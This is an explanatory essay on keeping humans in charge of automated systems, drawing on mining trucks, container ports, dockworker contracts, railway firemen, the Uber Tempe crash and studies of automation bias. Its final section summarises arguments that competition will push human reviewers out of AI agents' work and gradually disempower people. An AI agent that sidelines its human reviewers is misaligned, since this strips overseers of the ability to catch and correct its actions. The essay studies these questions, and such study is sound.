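Driverless mining trucks depend on the mine being a closed site, where one owner controls who and what may enter. A mining company can impose rules that a city couldn't impose on cyclists, such as requiring every vehicle to carry a transmitter and every visitor to have an escort. The trucks therefore didn't have to recognise everything that might appear on a public road, which helps explain why they were in commercial service years before robotaxis. Regulation was also light. Western Australia's safety regulator published a code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, several years after driverless trucks started running in the state.

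### From one Chilean mine to more than 2,000 trucks

Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, put its first commercial fleet of self-driving trucks to work in 2008 at Gabriela Mistral, a new copper mine in Chile. Rio Tinto began trials in the Pilbara the same year, and Caterpillar's trucks entered commercial service there around 2013. At the end of 2017, about a fifth of Rio Tinto's nearly 400 Pilbara trucks could drive themselves.

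The consultancy GlobalData counted just over 1,000 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022 and more than 2,000 by mid-2024. Komatsu and Caterpillar had each supplied roughly 700 by the end of 2024. Chinese mines have since added many smaller trucks. In May 2025 the power company Huaneng began operating a fleet of 100 electric ones at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia.

Most of the productivity figures come from mining companies and manufacturers. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each autonomous truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Fortescue, another Pilbara producer, has claimed a productivity gain of around 30%. Rio Tinto's 700 hours is believable because it is a little under two hours a day, about what a truck would lose to meal breaks and two shift changes. The cost figure is harder to judge because a company may convert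 its newest trucks and best-suited pits first, and mines seldom publish the records for individual trucks that outsiders would need to check this.

Rio Tinto also reported that its autonomous trucks had not injured anyone. Removing the driver almost certainly improves safety somewhat, because the driver is the person most exposed to a rollover or a jarring load. The risk to everyone else on the site is less clear. In 2014 an autonomous truck and a manned water cart collided at an intersection in a Pilbara mine. According to the state regulator, the truck was following its assigned route, but the water cart's driver did not expect it to turn. The computer had the positions of both vehicles, but the driver had no equally good way to tell what the truck would do next.

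### What one driver's seat costs

A truck that runs day and night needs four drivers on a roster of two weeks on and two weeks off, or about 4.5 with cover for leave and illness. Suppose each driver costs A$180,000 a year, including flights and a room at the camp. All the figures in this example are assumed.

| Per year | 50 trucks | 5 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers no longer needed (4.5 per truck at A$180,000) | A$40.5 million | A$4.1 million |
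| Six new round-the-clock posts (4.5 people each at A$200,000) | A$5.4 million | A$5.4 million |
| Net saving in labour | A$35.1 million | A loss of A$1.3 million |

With 50 trucks, the saving is about A$700,000 per truck each year. Over ten years at 8% interest, that would justify spending up to A$4.7 million to convert each truck, before counting the extra hours of work. With five trucks, the company would lose money even if the conversion were free, because a small fleet needs nearly as many controllers and technicians as a large one. Autonomous trucks have therefore spread mainly through very large mines.

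Those savings come from cutting jobs. In 2018, Suncor, a Canadian oil-sands company, announced that it would buy more than 150 autonomous trucks and expected to lose a net total of about 400 jobs. Unifor, the drivers' union, objected, but Suncor went ahead.

Mining companies in the Pilbara faced even less opposition. Unions there had been powerful until the 1980s, but they lost a bitter dispute at Robe River in 1986, and Hamersley Iron moved most of its workforce onto individual contracts in 1993. Both businesses later became part of Rio Tinto's Pilbara operations. By the time driverless trucks arrived, no union could stop the flow of ore from the region. Companies were also struggling to hire drivers during a mining boom, so many of the jobs the trucks replaced had not yet been filled.

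### Inside an automated container terminal

A quay crane lifts a container off the ship and onto the dock, a vehicle carries it to the storage yard, and a stacking crane puts it on a pile. Another lift later moves it onto a truck or train.

Garrido, in *The past, the present and especially the future of automation*, lists the ECT Delta terminal in Rotterdam among the first to automate. From 1993, driverless vehicles there followed transponders buried in the ground and automatic cranes stacked the containers, but people still drove the quay cranes. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023), in *Container Terminal Automation*, call a terminal semi-automated if only the stacking is automatic and fully automated if the transport from quay to yard is too, so a fully automated terminal can still have a person controlling every quay crane.

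| Step | Conventional terminal | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship to quay | Driver in the crane | Driver, in the crane or remote | Driver, in the crane or remote |
| Quay to yard | Driver in a vehicle | Driver in a vehicle | Driverless vehicle |
| Stacking | Driver in the crane | Computer, with remote help | Computer, with remote help |
| Securing containers on the ship | Dockworkers | Dockworkers | Dockworkers |

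Remote operators mostly help with the last few inches of lowering a container onto a road truck. A computer can stack identical containers in a fenced yard, but a truck may be parked slightly crooked, and its driver may have climbed out. An operator in an office therefore takes over with cameras and a joystick, then moves on to another crane.

Like a mine, a terminal yard is a closed site with a fence and one operator, but much more outside traffic crosses its boundary. The ships and trucks belong to different sets of companies, and both arrive late, with containers that may be damaged, oversized or wrongly described.

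Automation has spread slowly from Rotterdam. Knatz and colleagues found eight automated terminals during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and 62 in operation by early 2022, against about 1,300 container terminals worldwide. CBS News lists three fully automated terminals in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

### The evidence on speed

Automating a terminal has often made it slower. *Container Port Automation* (2021), a study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded that automated ports were generally no more productive than others. A port's size, location and organisation mattered more, according to Hansa's summary of the study, *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021).

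TraPac, in Los Angeles, planned for each quay crane to make 27 moves an hour after automating, but at first each made 20. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that a sample of automated ports was 7% to 15% less productive than conventional ones. One terminal manager told Knatz and colleagues that quay cranes with remote operators took 20% to 30% longer over each cycle. The manager was anonymous and was describing one company's cranes, but slower cycles would explain why few terminals have moved the crane drivers indoors.

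In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked for data on the effects of port automation and found none it could use, so its report *Port Infrastructure* (2024) relies on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and others. Two operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Cameras and sensors worked poorly in fog and rain that a driver could see through. Most interviewees still thought automation could increase a terminal's capacity.

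Unions and employers have each sponsored research that supports their own side. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation* describes a study that the federation and another dockworkers' body commissioned from a Barcelona research centre. The study found that fully automated terminals were no more productive than traditional ones. On the employers' side, the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study that found throughput during the pandemic was 44% higher at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach than at the others.

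These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the slow figures mostly measure crane speed, while throughput is the amount of cargo the whole terminal handles. Automatic cranes can stack containers closer together, so a terminal with no room to expand might handle more cargo with slower cranes, particularly when imports are piling up as they did in 2021. Managers of 32 automated terminals told Knatz and colleagues that they had expected bigger cuts in cost per container than they got, and had underestimated the gain from using land better. Still, the 44% doesn't show what automation caused, because terminals also differ in size, rail connections and customers.

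The two official studies differ on which terminals suit automation. The International Transport Forum favoured gateway terminals, which serve the surrounding region and so have steadier traffic than terminals that transfer containers between ships. People GAO interviewed favoured the transfer terminals, where the work is simpler because fewer containers leave by road. Both reasons are sensible and probably apply to different ports.

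One operator told GAO that injuries at its terminal had fallen from two or three a month to none since it installed automated stacking cranes, but the cranes had been running for only months. The International Transport Forum found little solid data showing an overall improvement in safety. Workers still have to secure containers on the ships, which is among the more dangerous jobs.

### Cheaper without being faster

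A terminal can lose speed and still save money on labour. Take TraPac's two crane rates and suppose, with invented staffing, that a conventional terminal needs 15 people for each working quay crane and an automated one needs 8, at $75 an hour each:

conventional: 15 × $75 ÷ 27 moves = $41.67 per container

automated: 8 × $75 ÷ 20 moves = $30.00 per container

With automation, labour costs 28% less per container, but each crane moves 26% fewer containers an hour. The slower unloading offsets some of the saving by keeping ships in port longer. Unloading 3,000 containers with five cranes would take 30 hours instead of 22.

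Faster vehicles or stackers wouldn't help much, because containers can't reach the yard faster than the quay cranes unload them. Automating the yard removes drivers from moving and stacking containers, the two steps that were not delaying the ship.

The terminal then has to pay for the equipment. At 1.5 million containers a year, a saving of $11.67 on each is $17.5 million, which over 20 years at 8% interest would cover an investment of about $172 million. At half that traffic it would cover $86 million. One of GAO's interviewees said a worthwhile return requires at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year. A TEU is the space of one 20-foot container, and since most containers are 40 feet long, that is roughly 1.5 million containers. Most US ports handle less. Some operators expected to need 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, by which time the equipment would be wearing out.

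The saving also disappears if the terminal can't reduce its crews. Dock labour can account for half of a conventional terminal's operating costs, but Knatz and colleagues point out that a terminal operator gains from automation only if its labour agreement allows fewer or smaller gangs. Otherwise, n·w in the removal condition doesn't change. A union that can fix gang sizes can therefore make automation unprofitable without banning any machines.

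### The West Coast sold the right to automate

Dockworkers on the US West Coast belong to the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which bargains with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) for every port in California, Oregon and Washington. The union accepted robots in its 2008 contract with the PMA, the *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document*, which recognises that new technology, including "robotic-operated marine terminals", "necessarily displaces traditional longshore work and workers".

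In return, the contract assigns the union the maintenance and repair of all present and future cargo-handling equipment, and treats that work as the equivalent of the jobs that robots replace. This assignment applies to any terminal that opened after July 1, 2008, including one that moved or reopened under a new operator. Listed existing terminals where other workers already did the repairs can keep those workers, even after introducing new technology.

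The Pacific Maritime Association later described this as a trade. Its *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019) quotes a passage calling the maintenance work "a huge gain for the Union", which in turn reinforced the employers' right to automate. Registered dockworkers who can't find full-time work can draw a guaranteed weekly income if they meet certain conditions.

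In a side letter to the 2008 deal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2008) and the union discussed two jobs on California's cranes: an extra worker beneath each crane in Los Angeles and Long Beach, and a signal person in Oakland. They recognised that robotics might displace both.

It is hard to say how many jobs the union gave up. A 2022 study commissioned by the ILWU and reported by SupplyChainBrain found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or some 600. The employers cite research showing that between 2015 and 2021 paid hours grew more than twice as much at the automated terminals as at the others. Both could be right, because if an automated terminal wins cargo from its neighbours, its own hours can rise while the port as a whole needs fewer people for each container. The employers' figure leaves out the work the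 neighbours lost, and the union's depends on an estimate of how many people the same cargo would have needed without automation.

Local members came to regret the bargain. In 2019 ILWU Local 13, which represents dockworkers in Los Angeles and Long Beach, appealed against a permit that APM Terminals needed to automate its Pier 400 terminal. The union had given up its right to object as a party to the contract, so it appealed as a member of the public. The employers called this an "end-run" around the contract. After months of protests and a dispute between the city council and the harbour commission, the company agreed to help pay for retraining and kept its permit.

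California's legislature ordered a study of the effects of port automation in 2020. UCLA Labor Center (2023) reported that a fourth terminal in the two ports was planning to automate. The employers say they still have the right to automate under the current contract, ILWU and PMA's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2022), which runs until July 2028.

### The East Coast strike and the contract that followed

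Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). The union has long made employers pay when technology took work from its members. After containers began to replace loose cargo, a 1960 arbitration award required ship operators to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Employers still pay these "container royalties", and part of the money goes to dockworkers as bonuses.

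The ILA's contract already limited automation before the union went on strike. It banned equipment "devoid of human interaction" (FreightWaves, *ILA*), and a clause quoted in Fortune (2024) blocked semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing.

On October 1, 2024, the union shut ports along the whole coast for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977. The union went back to work after the employers offered a 62% raise over six years, leaving automation to later talks. Those talks broke down in November. Angell (2024) reported in *Zero automation tolerance* that the union rejected outright the employers' proposal for semi-automated equipment. President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders in December and publicly opposed port automation. The two sides reached an agreement on January 9, 2025, six days before a second strike was due, according to the Congressional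 Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025).

Harold Daggett, the union's president, said the deal gave "full protections against automation", The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports. USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* (2024) is less absolute:

- It bans fully automated terminals and equipment until September 30, 2030, again meaning "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated quay cranes.
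- It allows new stacking cranes with remote operators. An ILA member must control the crane's movements when it is serving ships or trucks, and each crane needs at least one operator whenever it might be serving both.
- An employer that wants other new technology must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days, and any remaining issues go to binding arbitration within another 30.
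- An employer that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labour if the employer won't admit the violation.

The union can therefore delay a semi-automated machine for about six months, but it has no permanent veto, because an arbitrator may set the staffing after that.

The rule of one operator per crane is worth a lot to the union. Experienced ILA members have earned $54 an hour before overtime since October 1, 2026, so staffing a crane around the clock costs at least 8,760 × $54, or about $473,000 a year. If one remote operator could otherwise look after four cranes, the rule costs the employer roughly $355,000 per crane each year. The cost is lower where a crane works shorter hours or serves only ships, because local negotiators set the staffing for those times.

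Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that the employers would add one job per semi-automated crane, including at terminals that already had them. But the printed contract keeps current staffing on existing rail-mounted cranes and applies the new minimum only to cranes installed after the signing. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 of these cranes to the 116 it already had.

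| | West Coast | East and Gulf Coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals | Allowed since 2008 | Banned until September 2030 |
| Automated stacking | Allowed | Allowed with an operator for each crane at busy times |
| Main protection for workers | Maintenance work and a guaranteed income | Operating posts |
| Contract expires | July 2028 | September 2030 |

The ban may have cost the employers little. Few East Coast terminals have enough traffic to justify the cost of full automation, and remotely operated quay cranes have been slow elsewhere. Los Angeles and Long Beach handle far more cargo and had more to gain from robots, so West Coast employers had reason to pay for the right to use them. This explanation is an inference from the economics, since neither side has published how much it valued the clauses.

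The raise could make the next round of bargaining harder for the union. Experienced workers' basic pay will rise from $39 an hour before the strike to $63 in October 2029. Because each increase adds to what an employer would save by cutting a job, the union will need the automation ban more in 2030 than it did in 2024.

### Who can stop the cargo

A strike at a mine mostly hurts the mine's owner, because a steel mill can buy ore from a competitor. The owner loses sales, but it may have a stockpile at the port or another mine nearby. During a port strike, most of the losses fall on others, such as importers with goods stuck offshore and factories waiting for parts. They press the employers and the government to settle, so dockworkers have more bargaining power than the terminals' own losses would suggest.

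Shipping companies can avoid a strike at one port by using another. Both American dockworkers' unions have largely prevented this by bargaining for a whole coast, whereas no union has comparable control over the world's iron ore. Importers still shifted cargo from west to east during the long West Coast negotiations of 2022 and 2023. In November 2025 the ILA and dockworkers' unions from other countries met in Lisbon to organise against automation that removes jobs. If these unions ever acted together, diverting cargo would be even harder.

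Owning the site also makes mines easier to convert. A mining company constantly rebuilds its haul roads and can add self-driving equipment to trucks one pit at a time. A terminal that switches from ordinary vehicles to automatic stacking cranes has to dig up its yard and run two systems at once, with less space for customers. *Desktop research into historic automation projects of brownfield container terminals*, a Delft University of Technology study, found that most converted terminals had only semi-automated, partly because their operators expected fewer labour problems and faster ship handling than with full automation.

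Ports of Auckland, in New Zealand, tried to introduce driverless vehicles at its existing terminal. After years of delays and software problems, it abandoned the project in 2022, wrote off about NZ$65 million and kept its drivers.

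## Operators kept for liability and legitimacy

A contract that puts one dockworker at each crane at least leaves that worker something to control. Elsewhere, people have kept their jobs after losing most of their power over the machine, because a union insisted on it or because somebody had to answer for what the machine did. Keeping someone on to answer for the machine can produce a nominal operator, who is responsible for it but can do little to change what it does.

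### Telling a real operator from a nominal one

Four questions help to separate the two:

- Information: can the person see enough to tell that the machine is wrong?
- Time: can they work it out and act before the harm is done?
- Skill: have they done the task recently enough to do it well?
- Authority: can they overrule the machine without being punished for the delay?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the post exists in name only for that decision. For example, a generally licensed reactor operator watching several distant reactors might lack the required skill, and a floor broker whose software enters the orders might have no decision left to make.

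It also matters how often the person changes the outcome, but counting overrides is a poor way to find out. Someone who never overrules the machine may be asleep or may be supervising a very good machine. Someone who often overrules it may be making things worse:

errors prevented per decision = e × c − (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils. Suppose the machine gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but spoils 2.1% of the correct decisions. The reviewer then fixes 20 decisions and spoils about 20, for no net gain. If a better machine makes only 5 errors in 1,000, the same reviewer fixes 2 decisions and spoils about 21.

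The sum gives equal weight to all mistakes, though they often aren't equally bad. A person who stops a train 21 times unnecessarily and twice to save a life is well worth having. Measuring c requires planting known errors and seeing who catches them, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and kept water in the boiler while the engineer drove. Diesel engines removed the fireman's work, and according to Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, American railroads ran their first diesels in the early 1930s with only an engineer in the cab. The firemen's union brought the job back through bargaining. In 1935 it threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, which agreed to put a fireman on its streamlined passenger trains. A national agreement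 in 1937 required a fireman on main-line passenger diesels and on any diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels, which covered most of them. The union expected about 700 new jobs.

In 1956 the Canadian Pacific Railway proposed to drop firemen from freight and yard diesels. After a short strike, the two sides accepted an inquiry by a royal commission under Roy Kellock, a judge. It went through the duties that the union claimed for the fireman:

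| Claimed duty | The commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Relaying hand signals | Ground crews could signal the engineer directly, with radios or controls on both sides of the cab where the view was blocked |
| Keeping a lookout | On freight trains a trainman already sat on the fireman's side, and passenger trains managed with two people in the cab |
| Helping with the machinery | The railway gave engine crews no repair tools, and few alarms would require the engineer to stop the train |
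| Taking over from a sick engineer | The trainman could stop a freight train, and so could a dead-man control, which brakes when the driver lets go |

The commission concluded that freight and yard diesels didn't need firemen. Its best evidence was that other railways already ran without them, including a 357-mile line to the iron mines of Quebec and Labrador. This shows that railways could operate without firemen, but it doesn't compare accident rates. On freight trains, the fireman was a third person in the cab. The commission's argument about lookouts relied on the trainman staying, so it lends little support to later proposals for one-person freight trains in America.

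Canadian Pacific employed about 2,475 of these firemen and expected eventually to save $11.6 million a year. It offered to let everyone hired before April 1953 keep their jobs until they left or were promoted. Those hired in the next three years would get other railway work, or pay when there was none. The union still struck in May 1958, but other railway workers kept the trains running, and the union gave in after three days. Fewer than a hundred jobs were then at stake, according to an article from the following month reproduced by okthepk.ca, a railway history site.

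The United States had about 32,000 such firemen in 1958, who cost just over $200 million a year. A presidential commission found in 1962 that safety required them only in rare situations, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). With a national strike approaching in August 1963, Congress ordered compulsory arbitration, which Time called the first it had ever imposed in peacetime. The arbitrators ruled that almost all freight and yard firemen were "not necessary" and that railroads should phase them out gradually. A yard engine had to have a working dead-man control before its fireman could be removed. When the temporary award ended, the parties went back to court, and they didn't settle until 1972.

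Firemen had little power over the train and little responsibility for it, so nobody kept them to take the blame. Canadian Pacific told its crews in 1956 that the engineer was answerable for the locomotive.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes jobs in which the nearest human operator ends up taking the blame for an accident, although control lay largely with the system and the people who designed and managed it. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

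Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the angle had become so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, so each time a pilot did lower the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the sidestick what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

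Elish points out that certification rules count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

These pilots, though, weren't clearly nominal by the four tests. They had full authority and, at first, enough height and time to recover. Their information was poor, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbuses. French investigators listed system design and training among the causes, alongside the crew's actions. The accounts that reduced this to pilot error were mainly American headlines.

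Elish expects operators to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and the operator could see some sign of trouble. Neither condition held for the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technician had no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault by the time the accidents became widely known, so the blame went to the manufacturer. Her explanation is plausible, but a few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed under these conditions.

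### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The computer was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

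| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The computer detects Herzberg but never identifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The computer recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back its response for a second |
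| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The computer sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator a chance to act. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a crash, Uber's system wouldn't brake hard to make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the rest, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

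The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had a clear view and a brake pedal, and she had completed three weeks' training and 73 previous trips round the route. She passed all four tests, so she wasn't a nominal operator in the strict sense.

Still, Uber had designed a job that people do badly. The more reliable the automation, the less closely people watch it. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely looked at video from the cameras pointed at operators. When they did, they caught 18 operators using phones in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Vasquez spent 34% of her driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and nobody noticed. Fading attention can't fully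 excuse her, however, because she had the show playing from the start of the trip.

The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Elish, writing before the final report, thought the term "crumple zone" fitted the case. It fits the punishment better than the crash, since Vasquez could have prevented the crash.

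### Do people correct automated decisions?

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the algorithms' decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made "solely" by computer, some required that officials be free to disagree with the algorithm, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and blame the reviewing official when it fails. He proposed that an agency first show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit the whole plan to public review.

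Recent experiments mostly support his first point. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
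| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the computer was wrong. Users would soon stop trusting a real system that erred this often, so doctors might be even less alert with a more accurate one.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues, reports a larger experiment for the European Commission's research service. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is a serious problem for rules that rely on reviewers to catch bias, because reviewers who see one applicant at a time can't easily detect a pattern across thousands.

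The evidence is mixed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose in which of about 1,900 cases the judge would see an algorithm's assessment of the risk of releasing the defendant. Ben-Michael and colleagues found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the assessments did not significantly improve bail decisions, and that the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the judge.

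*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than whichever was better alone. Pairs tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The formula for errors prevented would predict this. The finding is a problem for human review because agencies usually automate a decision when they think the machine is better at it.

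### Robotaxi monitors and remote assistants

Robotaxi companies now divide Vasquez's job in several ways. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. In January 2026 it started offering some rides there with no employee on board. In California, where it lacked a permit for driverless service, it kept people in the driver's seat.

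Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a car's software cannot reliably determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who can answer or suggest a path. The software keeps driving the car and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 of these assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

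A remote assistant could do nothing about a pedestrian two seconds away, and Waymo doesn't rely on one for that. But an assistant can do harm when guiding a car that has stopped. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. Sharing assistants among cars also works only if the cars don't all need help at once. When a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars blocked junctions while they waited.

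Police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets them send a notice to the company instead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making the "user-in-charge" inside an approved car immune from prosecution for how it drives while it is driving itself. A company is responsible for the driving, which would remove much of the "crumple zone", where a human takes the blame for an automated system's failures.

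### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach and requires human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is failing
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
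- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

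The two articles cover information, skill and authority, but neither sets a minimum time for review. An employer could meet much of the wording with a well-trained reviewer who has 20 seconds for each case. The articles also don't require anyone to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches, which is roughly the evidence Green wanted.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars, trains and aircraft come under their own EU safety laws, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern robotaxis or cockpits.

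EU data protection rules restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German company's credit score could itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having an employee sign off on whatever the score indicates may therefore not be enough to exempt a decision from the rule.

### The case for keeping someone

Even a weak operator can be worth having. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. An investigator can also ask a person what they saw and why they acted, though the answer may be wrong. Vasquez, for example, told investigators she had been looking at the car's control tablet just before the crash, but its data and her phone records contradicted her. Questioning an operator therefore works best alongside good records.

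A person can also refuse to follow the system. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. He had minutes to think, understood the system's weaknesses and had the authority to report his own judgement. Operators with the same formal right to refuse will hardly ever use it if they have two seconds to decide or a quota to meet.

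The last argument for keeping operators is that they make it possible to return to manual control. After the 2009 collision, Washington's metro could return to manual driving almost at once because every train still had a driver. On a line built without drivers, the transit agency would have had to suspend service or find and train a workforce first. That option is worth paying for even if nobody uses it for years, but it is lost if the drivers stop practising.

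## What the cases can and cannot say about AI agents

An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, mostly without a person approving each step. A coding agent, for example, can read a bug report, change several files, run the tests and try again if they fail. A robotaxi or a credit-scoring program, by contrast, does one kind of job. Writers on AI disagree about whether industries will keep people in charge of agents, and they cite trading, aviation and nuclear power as evidence.

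### What the writers expect

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. More complex models are harder to test. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

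One argument is that people will keep control mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. The example given is robotaxis, where Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But the comparison covers only four companies, and the threat of losing a licence doesn't exist for most software.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), expects competition to push people out. A "tool" in this essay recommends an action and an "agent" carries it out. Gwern argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, partly because they can choose which data to learn from, and that they will also be worth more to their owners. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process:

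speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time that human review takes, and s is how many times faster the machine does everything else. Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of them for review. Removing the reviewer would save a fifth of the time. If an AI system then does the other eight hours in six minutes, the job takes 2 hours 6 minutes, nearly all of it review, and removing the reviewer would cut it to six minutes. An owner therefore saves a larger share of the job's time by removing the reviewer as the machine gets faster.

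The formula covers one job at a time, but a company can hire more reviewers to work in parallel. It also applies only when finishing sooner is valuable, as it is for a trade but not for a reactor running at steady power for 18 months. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure will remain. Gwern also doubted that human pilots make airliners safer, but airliners still carry two pilots ten years after the essay.

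*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the competition argument to the whole economy. Companies that insist on strict oversight lose business to those that don't. Employers pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI, and they stop training people for work they expect to automate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures could permanently deprive people of influence over the economy and the state, even if no AI system seizes power.

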